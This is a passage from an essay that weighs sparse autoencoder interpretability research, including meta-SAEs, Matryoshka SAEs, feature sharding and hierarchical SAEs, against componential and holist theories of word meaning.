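Leask and colleagues asked whether an SAE of any size finds what they call canonical units, which would be unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit can be divided further). Katz and Fodor's atomic concepts would have had to meet much the same conditions.

They tested whether smaller SAEs were complete by adding features from larger ones. If a feature improved the reconstruction, the smaller SAE had lacked that information. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had the information, which was now counted twice. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", while an SAE with 768 had nothing similar. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE. So SAEs also have incomplete coverage, but the problem is what an SAE of a given size leaves out rather than which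 kinds of word suit the method.

To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features with which to describe 49,152, using about four for each. Some of its analyses were:

| Feature | Parts found by the meta-SAE |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
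| rugby | sports, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android (the operating system) | mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The features are therefore not atomic, but their parts don't look like definitions. Starting with R has nothing to do with what *rugby* means, and Californian cities are at most associated with Android. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. The other 45% is a kind of residuum, since it includes whatever separates Einstein from other famous German-speaking scientists.

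Leask and colleagues conclude that the size of a dictionary is a subjective choice, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task. They don't mention Bolinger, but their conclusion is very close to his objection that an analyst can always divide further. The objection also applies to a meta-SAE, because someone has to choose its size. Grindrod sets Leask and colleagues' conclusion aside as preliminary because he thinks it rests on two SAEs. They used ten, eight for GPT-2 and two for Gemma 2 2B, so their evidence deserves more weight than he gives it.

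### Training for general features

Perhaps these faults come from the training and not from the idea of decomposition. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) divided the features of an SAE into five groups. The first group has to reconstruct the activation by itself, the first two groups have to reconstruct it together, and so on. The early features can't rely on later ones, so training pushes them to be general. In the four-word example, the first two features would have to reconstruct everything, and "male" and "adult" can do that exactly.

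They compared this with an ordinary SAE on Gemma-2-2B. Both had 65,536 features, about 40 of them active per token:

| | Ordinary SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

That is a large improvement for a small loss of accuracy, and it shows that SAEs don't inevitably cause absorption. The Matryoshka features were also less composite. In a separate comparison, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variation in their directions, compared with 55% of the variation in an ordinary SAE's directions.

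Matryoshka features are still not obviously components of meaning. Grindrod sampled 25 of them and found one for error handling in just-in-time compilation in the most general group and one for the word "the" in the most specific. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) states that the method doesn't guarantee that different training runs will produce the same useful features.

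The most active features may be the least suitable as parts of word meanings. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested more than 600 SAEs, including Matryoshka ones. They ranked features by dominance, a feature's average share of a token's total activity. A language model then used each feature's label to put three passages in order of how strongly they activated the feature. It got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the most active features had the clearest meanings.

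Dominant features are also more likely to be near-duplicates of others. Zhang and Wang describe a pattern they call sharding, in which several features point in nearly the same direction but are active in different contexts. In one pair from Pythia-160M, one feature is active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". The two were active together only seven times, but they made the word "aim" more likely by similar amounts. If "colour" were sharded this way, we would find one feature for colour after "the" and another after "whose", and neither would be the component a linguist had in mind.

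### A feature that needs a parent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, changed the structure of the SAE as well as its training. Each general feature has its own small SAE, with 16 or 64 more specific features. At most one of these can be active at a time, and only when the general feature is. One feature for marriage, for instance, has more specific ones for divorce and engagement. The design builds on earlier evidence that language models represent a specific concept as a sum:

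$$\text{corgi} = \text{dog} + (\text{corgi, given dog})$$

The term in brackets is what is left of *corgi* after subtracting *dog*, and it has the same form as *red* minus *colour*. Muchane and colleagues don't discuss Fodor, but their design suggests a reply to him. The remainder needn't be a possible meaning, because it never occurs without its parent, and it is still well defined as a direction. On this reply, *corgi* consists of one meaning and one difference rather than two meanings, so Katz and Fodor's account holds only in part.

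The design reconstructed activations much better than an ordinary SAE and reduced absorption. Muchane and colleagues also compared sentences with their translations, since a feature for a meaning should be active in every language. They took the eight most active features on the last token of each sentence. For English and French, the two sets shared about 3.8 features, compared with 3.1 for an ordinary SAE. More than half the features still differed, though some of the difference may be due to translations that end in a different word. Muchane and colleagues also report that some features remain hard to interpret and that reconstruction is far from perfect.

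### Parts or neighbours?

Grindrod returns to holism to explain what gives a word its meaning in a language model if features aren't the parts of word meanings. Holism is the view that words mean what they do partly because of their relations to other words. Language models tend to place words with similar meanings close together, and two models can have different numbers of dimensions and still place the same words near each other. Grindrod thinks this network of neighbours is what represents meaning. On his view, SAE features are extra points in the network, on the same level as words.

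The failures of SAEs leave room for holism, but they don't support it over the view that meanings are made of components. In the example with four words, *man* is closer to *woman* than to *girl*. Someone who believes in components will say this is because *man* and *woman* share one, while a holist will say the distances are more basic than the components. Both dictionaries reconstruct the same four points, so they imply the same distances. Grindrod claims only that holism is still possible, which seems right.

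Grindrod sees one threat to it, which is that there are infinitely many directions between any two, and a network with infinitely many points would be hard to make sense of. He replies that we shouldn't expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems". That is plausible for those two, but not for the days of the week, which Bhalla and colleagues found on a continuous loop in Llama 3.1 8B. Grindrod allows that some meanings are continuous, such as how tall someone has to be to count as tall. But the days of the week are separate words that the model represents continuously, so a network with one point for each day would leave out positions that affect what the model writes.
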